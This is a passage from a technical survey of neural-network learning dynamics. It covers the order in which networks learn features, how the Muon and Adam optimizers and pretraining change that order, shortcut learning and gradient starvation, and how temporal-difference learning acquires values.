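In a simulation with $p=20$ and a pattern made of three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, a network with 18 neurons learned the waves from largest to smallest. The neurons divided into groups, each tuned to one wave. The larger waves also had lower frequencies, so we cannot tell from the simulation alone whether the order came from size or from a preference for smooth functions. In the theorem, the order depends only on size. The usual way of encoding the numbers, a single 1 among zeros, makes all the waves equally large, so their order depends on the random starting weights.

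The rule requires a two-layer network with small starting weights and units that output zero when their input is zero. Kunin and colleagues have no general proof that it matches gradient flow. They note that in practice the loss often falls without visible steps, so the rule may apply only in some regimes, although a smooth curve could also consist of many small steps.

The table compares the predictions.

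| Prediction | Assumptions | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel first | Weights barely move | Time to learn single polynomials of equal size in feature-learning ReLU networks (Karkada and colleagues) | Two-direction example with small weights; staircase targets |
| Strongest input-output mode first | Linear network; small, balanced weights; inputs aligned with the modes | Simulated linear networks; roughly, plateau lengths for pairs of MNIST digits (Zhang and colleagues) | Large or unbalanced starting weights; single-output tasks, where features blend into one mode |
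| Kernel turns towards the task before the loss falls | Small weights; whitened inputs | ReLU and convolutional networks on whitened images (Atanasov and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 images without whitening, where the kernel keeps turning |
| Neuron that first accumulates enough utility activates next | Two layers; very small weights | Proof for diagonal linear networks; simulations of linear attention and modular addition (Kunin and colleagues) | No theory for deeper networks; may not apply where the loss falls smoothly |

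## How the optimizer and the starting weights change the order

The solvable models described so far mostly assume plain gradient descent from small random weights. Engineers usually train large models with optimizers that rescale each update, and they often start from weights produced by earlier training. Either choice can change the order in which even a two-layer linear network learns features.

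### Muon: equal steps in every direction

Muon is an optimizer that treats a layer's weights, and therefore their gradient, as a matrix. It keeps the gradient's input and output patterns but sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Muon has become a common default because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model. The paper's theory is about spectral gradient descent, which makes the singular values exactly equal and leaves out momentum, Muon's running average of past gradients.

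In a balanced two-layer linear network, gradient descent changes the two weights of a mode at the rates $b(s-ab)$ and $a(s-ab)$. With aligned weights, these rates are the singular values of the gradients, so spectral gradient descent replaces them all with 1:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{db}{dt}=1\ \text{ while } ab<s,\qquad u(t)=\min(t^2,\,s)$$

One unit of time is now the time a weight takes to grow by 1. A mode of strength $s$ is fully learned at $t=\sqrt{s}$, so modes of strength 1 and 3 finish at $t=1$ and $t\approx1.73$. *To Use or not to Use Muon* proves this for whitened inputs and tiny aligned starting weights, following earlier work by Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues. The learned strengths of the two modes are equal until $t=1$, so the weaker mode finishes first only because it has less far to grow.

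In the robin and duck example, gradient descent learns what the birds have in common before it learns how they differ. Spectral gradient descent finishes learning the difference when it has learned only half of the common part. The model then predicts two hours on land and none on water for the robin, and the reverse for the duck, which gives the right difference between the birds but too few total hours for each.

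There are no plateaus, because a tiny gradient near a saddle produces a step as large as any other. The size of the starting weights therefore hardly matters. However, steps also stay large when almost no error remains. In simulations, modes that had already been learned oscillated around their targets, and adding momentum did not stop this.

The rule that weak modes finish first requires whitened inputs. If the inputs vary independently with unequal variances $d$, the same derivation gives a completion time of $\sqrt{s/d}$, which is the square root of the target coefficient, so directions with smaller coefficients finish first. In the two-direction example from the previous section, direction A (coefficient 0.25) finishes at 0.5 and B (coefficient 3) at 1.73, which is the lazy order even though the weights start near zero.

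In the simplified attention network that infers a linear rule from examples, spectral gradient descent learns input directions in the same order as gradient descent, but with smaller gaps between their learning times. If one direction has an eighth of the variance of another, gradient descent takes 64 times as long to learn the lower-variance direction from the same starting size. Spectral gradient descent takes only twice as long when the network sees many examples per prompt. With 20 heads and two directions to learn, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task needed, while spectral gradient descent activated all of them.

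A linear network with a single output is another exception, because the gradient for each weight matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Equalizing the singular values therefore changes the length of the step but not its direction. This matters for shortcuts because, on the two-number version of Waterbirds, the network would still begin with a blend of bird and background. It should correct the blend sooner than under gradient descent, since its steps do not shrink with the remaining error.

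### What Muon does on small nonlinear tasks

*To Use or not to Use Muon* tests the full optimizer on a convolutional network. Each training image contains a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also identifies the digit, so the two features predict the label equally well. To see which feature the network relied on, the experimenters tested it on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

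The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the network trained with Muon. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training ten times longer did not change this. A linear classifier could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network throughout training, so the choice of optimizer affected which feature the output relied on but not which features the network represented.

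When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, but when it was bright, Muon did better. This fits the linear theory if the digit is the stronger feature in the first case and the pixel is in the second, because SGD learns the stronger feature first while Muon learns both together. However, peak accuracy is the highest accuracy at any point in the run, and finding that point requires test images without the shortcut, which designers may not have.

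A second task tested whether networks reuse one solution across settings. A linear network received a number from 1 to 4 from one of seven input sources, each of which encoded the numbers differently, and had to produce the matching pattern at one of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs. The network trained with SGD answered correctly on all 49 pairs, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent did so only on the 14 it had seen. Under SGD, a hidden representation that serves many pairs receives a larger gradient than one that serves a single pair, so it grows faster and becomes dominant. Spectral gradient descent removes that advantage by equalizing the gradient's singular values.

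In the third task, a small transformer continued number sequences around a cycle of eight. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was tested on a step of −2. When trained with SGD, it learned the unseen step nearly as well as the step of 2, but with Muon, Adam or AdamW (a variant of Adam) it did not. This is weak evidence about language models, because SGD lost its advantage when the experimenters switched to cross-entropy loss, or added layer normalization or the usual fully connected layers, all of which are standard in language models.

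### Adam: equal steps for every weight

Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Without the averaging over past steps, Adam becomes signGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares signGD with gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network. One class is a cluster of points on the left, and the other is two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well using horizontal position alone, but a bent boundary that also uses vertical position makes fewer errors. The paper proves that under gradient flow every hidden unit ends up aligned with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is straight. Under signGD, the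 units that detect the right-hand class settle at 45 degrees, some pointing up and some down, and the boundary bends. The gradient for these units is smaller in the vertical direction than in the horizontal one, but signGD uses only the sign of each component, so it updates the weights equally in both directions.

The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. They describe where training ends, not the order in which the network learns the two coordinates. In experiments on real data, Vasudeva and colleagues report that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds and three other benchmarks with shortcuts. But in the digit-and-pixel task, SGD beat Adam when the pixel was faint. Making learning speeds more equal seems to help when the shortcut is the stronger feature and hurt when the intended feature is stronger.

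In a diagonal linear network, signGD follows the same equations as spectral gradient descent, so those equations also give the signGD result for the Waterbirds example with the stronger background. Both weights start near zero and grow together as $t^2$ until $t=0.48$, when the background weight reaches 0.23 and begins to shrink. The bird weight keeps growing and passes half strength at $t=0.71$, which is 1.8 times as long as the background weight took to reach 0.15. Under gradient flow, that ratio was about 13. The background still dominates the network's answers at first, but the period in which stopping training would leave the network dependent on this shortcut is much shorter.

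Fully connected networks may behave differently. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) trained a fully connected two-layer linear network with Adam, and it still learned the strongest mode before the weaker ones. Problems with larger targets did take longer, as the theory of equal steps predicts.

A likely reason is that Adam equalizes the step sizes of weights, not of modes. Suppose a hidden unit in the robin and duck network has outgoing weights that favour the common part and the contrast equally. The gradients on its two incoming weights are in the ratio $4+2$ to $4-2$, or 6 to 2. Both are positive, so signGD moves the unit entirely along the common part, the stronger mode. With random starting weights, about 70% of the units would begin along the common part and the rest along the contrast. Rahaman and colleagues also used Adam in their sine-wave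 experiments, in which slow waves came first.

### Starting from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on a new task. In the linear model, pretraining gives some modes a head start. If the weights are aligned and balanced, the equation for a single mode is enough to work out how fine-tuning proceeds.

Suppose pretraining has left a mode at strength 3 and the new task has no use for it, so its target strength is 0. Gradient flow gives

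$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=-2u^2,\qquad u(t)=\frac{3}{1+6t/\tau}$$

The mode takes $16.5\tau$ to shrink to 1% of its strength, although it would take only $2.1\tau$ to grow from 0.001 to 99%. If a later task requires the mode again, it starts from 0.03 and reaches half strength in $0.77\tau$ instead of $1.33\tau$. Under spectral gradient descent, unlearning would take as long as learning, 1.73 units of time.

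This decay happens only if the fine-tuning inputs vary along the mode's input pattern. Otherwise the mode's gradient is zero, and in this model fine-tuning leaves the feature at its pretrained strength, even when the loss on the new task is zero.

A pretrained feature can also keep a network from learning a shortcut. Suppose pretraining leaves the diagonal network for Waterbirds with a bird weight of 0.5 and a background weight of 0.001. The bird feature then accounts for the labels so quickly that the background weight never exceeds about 0.007. If the background weight instead starts at its plateau of 0.3 and the bird weight at 0.001, the bird weight reaches half strength at about $18\tau$, compared with $14\tau$ when both start small. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would not capture this difference, because the data are the same in both cases.

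Real networks usually get a new output layer for the new task. A common method trains this layer first, with the pretrained features frozen, and then trains everything. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that the error left after the first phase limits how far the features move in the second. If the new layer already fits the training labels, little error remains to change the features. The features changed much more after a short first phase than after a long one, when they mostly stretched along their original directions.

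Ren trained the new layer on softened labels, which give the correct class 90% of the weight and spread the rest evenly over all the classes, so that some error would remain when the second phase began with ordinary labels. On a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on another set of photographs, this tripled a measure of how far the features had turned and raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.3%. The accuracy gain is small, but the experiment shows that the feature change depends on the remaining error. If a pretrained shortcut feature fits the new labels through the new layer, the same mechanism would leave little error to drive learning of the intended feature.

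### Learning within a context

A network can also learn without changing its weights. Rabinowitz trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running internal state, on millions of short linear regression problems. Each problem had a new target matrix and 20 examples, and the network had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. The weights stayed fixed after training, so anything the network learned about a new problem was stored in its internal state.

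| Comparison | Ordinary network | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Mode with a singular value 50 times smaller | 9 times as long to learn | 1.05 times |
| Sine wave with five cycles instead of one | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times |

The LSTM learned the modes of a new problem at almost the same time, from roughly a thousandth of the data. The same LSTM trained on a single regression problem learned the strong modes first, so the architecture did not cause the near-simultaneous learning.

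The best possible estimate recovers strong and weak modes at the same average rate when there is almost no noise, because each example then shows almost exactly what the target matrix does along one input direction. In a problem with five inputs, this estimate contains on average 40% of every mode after two examples and nearly all of every mode after five. Gradient descent learns weak modes slowly because their gradients are small, not because the data contain less information about them.

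Meta-training also limited what the LSTM could learn. It underestimated modes much stronger than those in its training. When Rabinowitz trained another LSTM only on waves with three to five cycles, it did not fit other frequencies at all. What such a network learns from its examples, and in what order, thus depends much more on the problems in its earlier training than on the strength of the patterns in those examples.

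Language models also learn from examples in their prompts while their weights stay fixed, and the order in which they learn within a prompt may differ from the order under gradient descent. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from small LSTMs that each handled one family of problems. Rabinowitz expects that a more general system, which first has to work out what task it faces, could learn in a different order.

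The simplified attention network shows both orders. Gradient descent adds its heads one at a time, so a network whose training stops after the first head can infer the rule only along the direction in which the inputs vary most, however many examples the prompt contains. Once the network has learned all its heads and the prompts are long, each head corrects for the variance of its own direction, and the average estimate is equally accurate in every direction.

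## When the feature learned first suppresses the others

A network learns from its errors, so once one feature accounts for the labels, little error remains for learning another. In the diagonal network for Waterbirds, this delayed learning the bird feature but did not prevent it. How long the delay lasts, and whether it ends, depends mostly on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

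### Two pathways, one target

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, study linear networks with gates, set in advance by the experimenter, that switch connections on or off for each example. Different examples can use different pathways, so these networks can compute nonlinear functions. A gated network with four pathways, each active on one of the four XOR examples, learns XOR. The exact solution for its training closely matches the training of an ordinary ReLU network with small starting weights.

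What drives learning in a pathway is the part of its input-output correlation that all the pathways to the same output have not yet captured between them. If each pathway has two balanced layers and a single mode, the equation for the strength $u_p$ of pathway $p$ becomes

$$\tau\frac{du_p}{dt}=2u_p\Big(s_p-\sum_j d_{jp}\,u_j\Big)$$

Here $s_p$ is the average product of the target and the input to pathway $p$, and $d_{jp}$ is the average product of the inputs to pathways $j$ and $p$. The sum includes every pathway, so each one reduces the error left for the others to correct.

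Give the bird and the background a pathway each, with the background again entering at three times the strength, and suppose that every training picture shows a bird on its matching background. Both pathways then share the error $e=1-u_1-3u_2$:

$$\tau\frac{du_1}{dt}=2u_1\,e,\qquad \tau\frac{du_2}{dt}=6u_2\,e$$

The background's exponential growth rate is always three times the bird's. If both strengths start at 0.001, then $u_2/0.001=(u_1/0.001)^3$ throughout training. The error reaches zero when $u_1\approx0.007$ and $u_2\approx0.33$, so further training changes nothing. The background then supplies 99.3% of the output and the bird 0.7%, although the bird predicts the label perfectly.

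Counterexamples change this outcome. If a share $\lambda$ of the pictures shows a bird on the wrong background, the background alone cannot remove all the error. Once learning of the background has levelled off, the bracket in the bird's equation is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)(1-u_1)$, which is small but not zero.

| Share of counterexamples | Bird's growth rate compared with the start | Bird reaches half strength |
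|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | about $14\tau$ |
| 1% | 4% | about $63\tau$ |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about $620\tau$ |
| none | 0 | never |

Under the same equations, pathways that serve many kinds of example grow faster. This advantage let SGD handle unseen source-output pairs in the comparison with Muon. If one pathway is active on all examples and two others are each active on half of them, the shared pathway grows at twice the rate of the others. Starting from 0.001, it ends up supplying 97% of every output. In a similar task with 49 source-output pairs, Saxe and colleagues trained a gated network on 28 of them, and it also handled the other 21.

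### Gradient starvation

These equations assume squared error. Most classifiers train on the logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. The margin $\gamma$ of an example is its label (+1 or −1) times the network's output, and the example's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. An example that the network classifies correctly and confidently using one feature therefore contributes almost nothing to learning the others.

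*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and warned that a network may never learn features that are very informative but rare. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They proved that this happens in the lazy regime for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof uses a logistic loss with a small penalty on large weights (weight decay), which gives training a definite endpoint.

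A simpler calculation shows the effect. Let every example contain two features that agree with the label, with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let the network put weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ on them. With a penalty of $0.05\,(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, the network's response to each feature at the optimum is

$$z_i=s_i\theta_i=\frac{10\,s_i^2}{1+e^{z_1+z_2}}$$

If both features have strength 1, each response is about 1.06. Tripling the first feature's strength raises its response to about 3.0 and lowers the second feature's response to 0.34, even though the second feature is unchanged.

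In the lazy regime, the components of the error decay independently under squared error. The logistic loss couples them, because each example's weight in the gradient depends on all the features in that example.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, Adam and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

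Penalizing the size of the network's outputs instead of its weights did restore it. They call this method spectral decoupling, and in their equations it removes the term through which one feature affects another. They also point out that starvation can be useful, since ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the strongest one still predicts the label in new data.

### How strong a shortcut has to be

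A fixed kernel also gives a simple condition for when the shortcut dominates early training. Suppose a training step on one picture affects another through two terms, one of size $\beta_c$ if the two pictures show the same kind of bird and one of size $\beta_s$ if they have the same kind of background. Each term has the opposite sign if the pictures differ. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training pictures in which bird and background match. From zero output, the margin on a picture where they do not match grows at first in proportion to

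$$\beta_c-\beta_s\,(2\alpha-1)$$

The network therefore begins by misclassifying these pictures if $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves this condition for a simple model of the data in the lazy regime. When $\alpha$ is 95%, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature. This threshold rises to 2 times at 75% and 5 times at 60%.

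The condition applies only to the start of training. In the one-layer example with the strong background, the two strengths are 9 and 1, so the condition holds easily, but the network still switched to the bird at about $t=3.2$. Fazla and Hashemi also leave the strengths unknown, so someone would have to measure them before using the condition to make a forecast. They checked the order of learning on a standard image classifier trained on Waterbirds, and the part of its output due to the background settled much sooner than the part due to the bird.

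*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tries to measure how available a shortcut is, using 500 training pictures from Waterbirds. The measure was correctly higher for a shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label. It missed a second shortcut, which arose because landbirds outnumber waterbirds. The paper concludes that the measure cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

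### A linear shortcut in an XOR task

Lazy models keep the hidden layer's features fixed, so they cannot show a shortcut preventing a network from building the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network that has to build that feature. Each example has $d$ inputs of +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match. The third input, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. A two-layer ReLU network starts from small weights and trains both layers at once on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch at every step.

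The shortcut has leap 1 and XOR has leap 2, and this difference shapes all three phases of training.

First, the weight on the shortcut in every hidden unit very quickly takes the same sign as that unit's output weight. From then on, each unit pushes the output towards the shortcut's answer.

The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network classifies typical examples using only the third input.

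Most of training happens in the last phase. As the margin $\gamma$ on ordinary examples rises, the shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights is suppressed by a factor of about $e^{-\gamma}$. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about $\ln(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, accuracy tends to 1 on examples that agree with the shortcut and to 0 on counterexamples as $d$ grows. With suitable starting weights, the number of examples seen by then is about $d$ times a power of $\ln d$, which earlier work showed is enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR without a shortcut.

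The theorem requires the share of counterexamples to vanish faster than $1/\ln d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. It describes the network at only one point in time, so it does not show that the network keeps the shortcut forever. If the share is instead a constant $\lambda$, the shortcut weights stop growing once the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of $1-\lambda$, which is 90% if one example in ten contradicts the shortcut. At that point the gradients on the shortcut weights from ordinary examples and counterexamples cancel, but both kinds of example still push the network towards XOR.

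For an idealized single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight:

$$t^\star=\frac{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^\star}/w_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^\star},\qquad \gamma^\star=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Here $w_0$ is the XOR weight when the shortcut levels off, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $w_0=0.001$, the crossing comes at a time of about 18 if 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 84 if 1% are, and 570 if 0.1% are. As in the linear network, rarer counterexamples delay the intended feature, and only their complete absence prevents the network from learning it.

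The evidence for whole networks trained with a constant share of examples that contradict the shortcut is preliminary, because it comes from simulations with 100 inputs. When that share was 10%, the XOR weights of a network with ten hidden units stayed suppressed. With a larger share, several units learned XOR at around step 500, and in a network with 50 units the average margins became positive on both groups of examples. The units then formed two sets, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, and the network kept the shortcut units even after it had learned XOR.

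These phases matter for methods that use the order of learning to remove a shortcut. Just Train Twice stops training a first network early, then gives more weight to that network's mistakes in a second round, on the assumption that they are mostly counterexamples. The first network has to train past LaBonte and Muthukumar's first two phases, because its mistakes before then may have little to do with the shortcut.

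### Networks that ignore a usable feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the suppression can be complete. They trained networks on images that joined an MNIST digit and a CIFAR photograph, where either half predicted the label. The networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

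To measure how much a network relied on one half of each picture, Shah and colleagues shuffled that half among the test examples and checked whether the network still ranked the two classes correctly. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. On artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each fully predictive, shuffling the complex features left the score at 1. Shuffling only the simple feature reduced it to 0.5, even though the complex features were intact.

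These datasets contain no examples that the first feature gets wrong, so the network can fit them without learning the second. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, add that the extreme results come from partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. Natural images rarely consist of two separable halves that each predict the label perfectly.

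*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore varies a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, separately from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In its experiments, networks could rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. On natural images, standard vision networks relied on features outside the object more than the statistics of the data justified. The paper's theory shows that the bias toward available features is inevitable for a ReLU network with one hidden layer but does not arise in a linear one. This fits the earlier result that a linear network trained with squared error eventually relies on the bird alone.

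The complexity of the intended feature relative to the shortcut also matters. LaBonte and Muthukumar list the findings of *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024). Easier shortcuts made the intended feature emerge more slowly, and networks kept the shortcut after learning the intended feature. Networks did not always learn the two features in separate phases, and separate groups of units learned each one. The XOR theorem proves the first finding for one case, and the simulations reproduce the others.

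Paren set predictivity and availability exactly, using parities as features. Five weak features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, so a majority vote over them would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent. A sixth feature always agreed with the label but depended on more inputs. With 8,000 training examples, multi-layer perceptrons and transformers fitted the data almost perfectly but struggled to use the sixth feature when it depended on ten or more inputs. With fresh examples in every batch, the perceptrons again improved and the transformers again often did worse.

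Which feature a network comes to rely on also depends on its architecture. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attribute much of the preference for simple functions to ReLUs. They trained the activation function to improve generalization on each task, and in cases of shortcut learning, different learned activation functions led the network to use different image features. A ranking of features measured on one architecture may therefore not hold for another.

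### Refitting only the last layer

In the grey-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues, networks that had relied on the background could still tell the birds apart. When a network has kept the intended feature, removing its reliance on the shortcut takes little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues refit only the last layer, using examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

Refitting the last layer works only if the hidden layer already carries the suppressed feature. In the two-pathway example, after training without any counterexamples, the weight from the bird input to its hidden unit has grown only from 0.03 to 0.08, so the hidden unit barely responds to the bird. An output weight of 12 would compensate, and refitting the last layer could produce that weight. The network hardly learned the bird, but the input already contained it as a separate number, and the random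 starting weights passed it on.

XOR is different because the hidden layer has to combine two inputs. In the setting of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the XOR weights hardly grow beyond their starting size. Refitting the last layer then means learning XOR from nearly random features, which takes on the order of $d^2$ examples instead of about $d$. If counterexamples make up a constant share of the data, some hidden units learn XOR, and refitting only has to give them more weight.

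Experiments on images show the same split. The cars and trucks in Kirichenko and colleagues' composite pictures were recoverable only if some training pictures contradicted the shortcut. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) trained two-layer networks on pairs of digits and CIFAR photographs in ten classes. The networks relied mainly on the digits, and the paper found signs that training also erased some of the initial random features. If so, a last layer refitted after training would have fewer features to use than one fitted before training.

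Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on digit-photograph pairs in successive rounds, using a method designed to make them learn features they would otherwise neglect. Classifiers trained on the middle layers recovered much less about the photographs from early-round networks than from late-round ones. This is evidence against the idea that networks always learn the neglected feature and only need a new last layer to use it.

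### More data and the choice of feature

Counterexamples also become more numerous as a dataset grows, even if their share stays the same. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to predict which feature a network relies on at a given dataset size. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a solution is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus the number needed to correct its predictions of the labels:

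$$\text{cost}=L+N\,D$$

$L$ is the length of the model's description, $N$ the number of examples and $D$ the average number of extra bits per label. A model that uses the shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The model that uses the intended feature becomes cheaper when

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{intended}}}$$

Suppose the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, encoding the labels with it takes 0.29 bits each, so the switch to the intended feature happens at about 3,500 examples. If it is right 99% of the time, encoding takes 0.08 bits per label, and the switch happens at about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut is always right, the switch never happens, as in the pathway equations.

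Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with the digit's colour as an easier but less reliable clue. They estimated $L$ by training networks on one feature at a time, with the others shuffled, and adding up the excess loss until the network had learned the feature. A feature that a network learns from few examples thus counts as simple. Across many settings, the predicted switching points correlated with those of trained networks at 0.976. The networks moved from one feature to the other gradually, whereas in the theory they switch all at once.

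The result is a kind of forecast, but the experimenters already knew the candidate features and could isolate each one. It also concerns the number of training examples, not training time. If the data contain enough counterexamples, a network may learn the shortcut first at every dataset size and still rely on the intended feature at the end. In Paren's experiments with two features, one of them right 85% of the time, both architectures learned to use the better feature in all cases once they had at least 80,000 examples. The transformers also trained for longer on larger datasets.

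More data can also move a network away from the intended feature. Marty and colleagues added a small watermark to the pictures. It predicted the label more reliably than the digit's shape, but only for a network that had memorized many different patterns. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. With more examples, memorizing the watermarks became worthwhile, and the networks switched to this shortcut, which was the most complex feature in the data and the last one they adopted.

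## The order in which temporal-difference learning acquires values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns which situations lead to more of them. Many agents do this with a network whose training targets depend partly on its own predictions, so the targets change during training, unlike the fixed labels used to train an image classifier. This changes the order in which the network learns.

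### Values and bootstrapped targets

Researchers call the situations states and the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight of a reward falls with its delay. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a value of 100.

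One way to learn values is to wait until an episode ends, add up its discounted rewards and train the network towards the sum. This Monte Carlo method is ordinary regression. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, TD learning trains the estimate for $s$ towards

$$r+\gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the network's current estimate for the next state. Using an estimate as a target in this way is called bootstrapping. The update treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the same weights. As Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, explain, the average update therefore need not be the gradient of any fixed loss, and training can oscillate or diverge.

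### Smooth values come last

In the simplest case, the network is a table with one weight per state, the policy is fixed and every state gets equally many updates. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities that one state follows another, and $R$ the list of average rewards. The average update is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=R+\gamma PV-V$$

The right-hand side is zero at the true values, so the error $E$, the estimate minus the true value, obeys $dE/dt=-(I-\gamma P)E$. Suppose $P$ is symmetric, which means that the agent is as likely to step from one state to another as to step back. The error then splits into eigenvectors of $P$, and the component with eigenvalue $p$ shrinks as

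$$e^{-(1-\gamma p)\,t}$$

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call a function smooth if its value at each state is close to its expected value one step later. The eigenvalue $p$ measures this smoothness. A component with $p=1$ is the same everywhere, and one with $p=-1$ changes sign at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the half-lives under TD learning are 69 time units for $p=1$, 0.69 for $p=0$ and 0.35 for $p=-1$, while under Monte Carlo training every component has a half-life of 0.69. TD learning therefore fits the smoothest parts of the value function last, the reverse of the usual spectral bias.

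For example, suppose each step takes an agent to a red or a blue room with equal probability, and only the red room gives a reward, of 1. The true values are 50.5 for the red room and 49.5 for the blue room. Estimates that start at zero reach about 2.9 and 1.9 after 5 time units. The difference between them is then 99% of its true value, while their average is 5% of its true value.

An agent that chooses between the rooms needs only the difference between their values, so learning the average late does not hurt its choices. Other slow components matter more. For example, if the agent crosses between two halves of a building on only 1% of its steps, the component that represents which half is better has $p=0.98$ and a half-life of 23.

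Temporal-difference learning takes many updates to account for rewards far in the future. If all estimates start at zero and each update sets every estimate equal to its target, then after $k$ updates each estimate equals the expected discounted reward over the next $k$ steps. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and one door gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing immediately and 0.1 at every later step. The second door is worth 9.9, but the estimates favour the first until the twelfth update.

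This delay is hard to see in the training loss. Lyle and colleagues show that an error in a component contributes to the squared TD error in proportion to $(1-\gamma p)^2$. An error of 1 in the constant component adds only 0.0001, compared with 1 for a component with $p=0$, so the loss can be close to zero while every value is far too low.

Lyle and colleagues illustrated the order on MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the states into a grid and found that 25 of the smoothest components converged more slowly than 25 with negative eigenvalues. The decay formula also holds for many matrices that are not symmetric. However, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the components may then not be at right angles, in which case the size of a coefficient no longer equals the estimate's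 projection onto that component.

### Networks that favour smooth functions

In a neural network, an update to one state also changes the values of others. For a network in the lazy regime, Lyle and colleagues multiply the average update by the kernel:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=K\,(R+\gamma PV-V)$$

If $K$ and $P$ have the same eigenvectors, an error component with eigenvalue $\kappa$ under $K$ and $p$ under $P$ decays at the rate $\kappa\,(1-\gamma p)$. For smooth components, $\kappa$ is usually large and $1-\gamma p$ is usually small, so the two factors have opposite effects on how quickly these components are learned.

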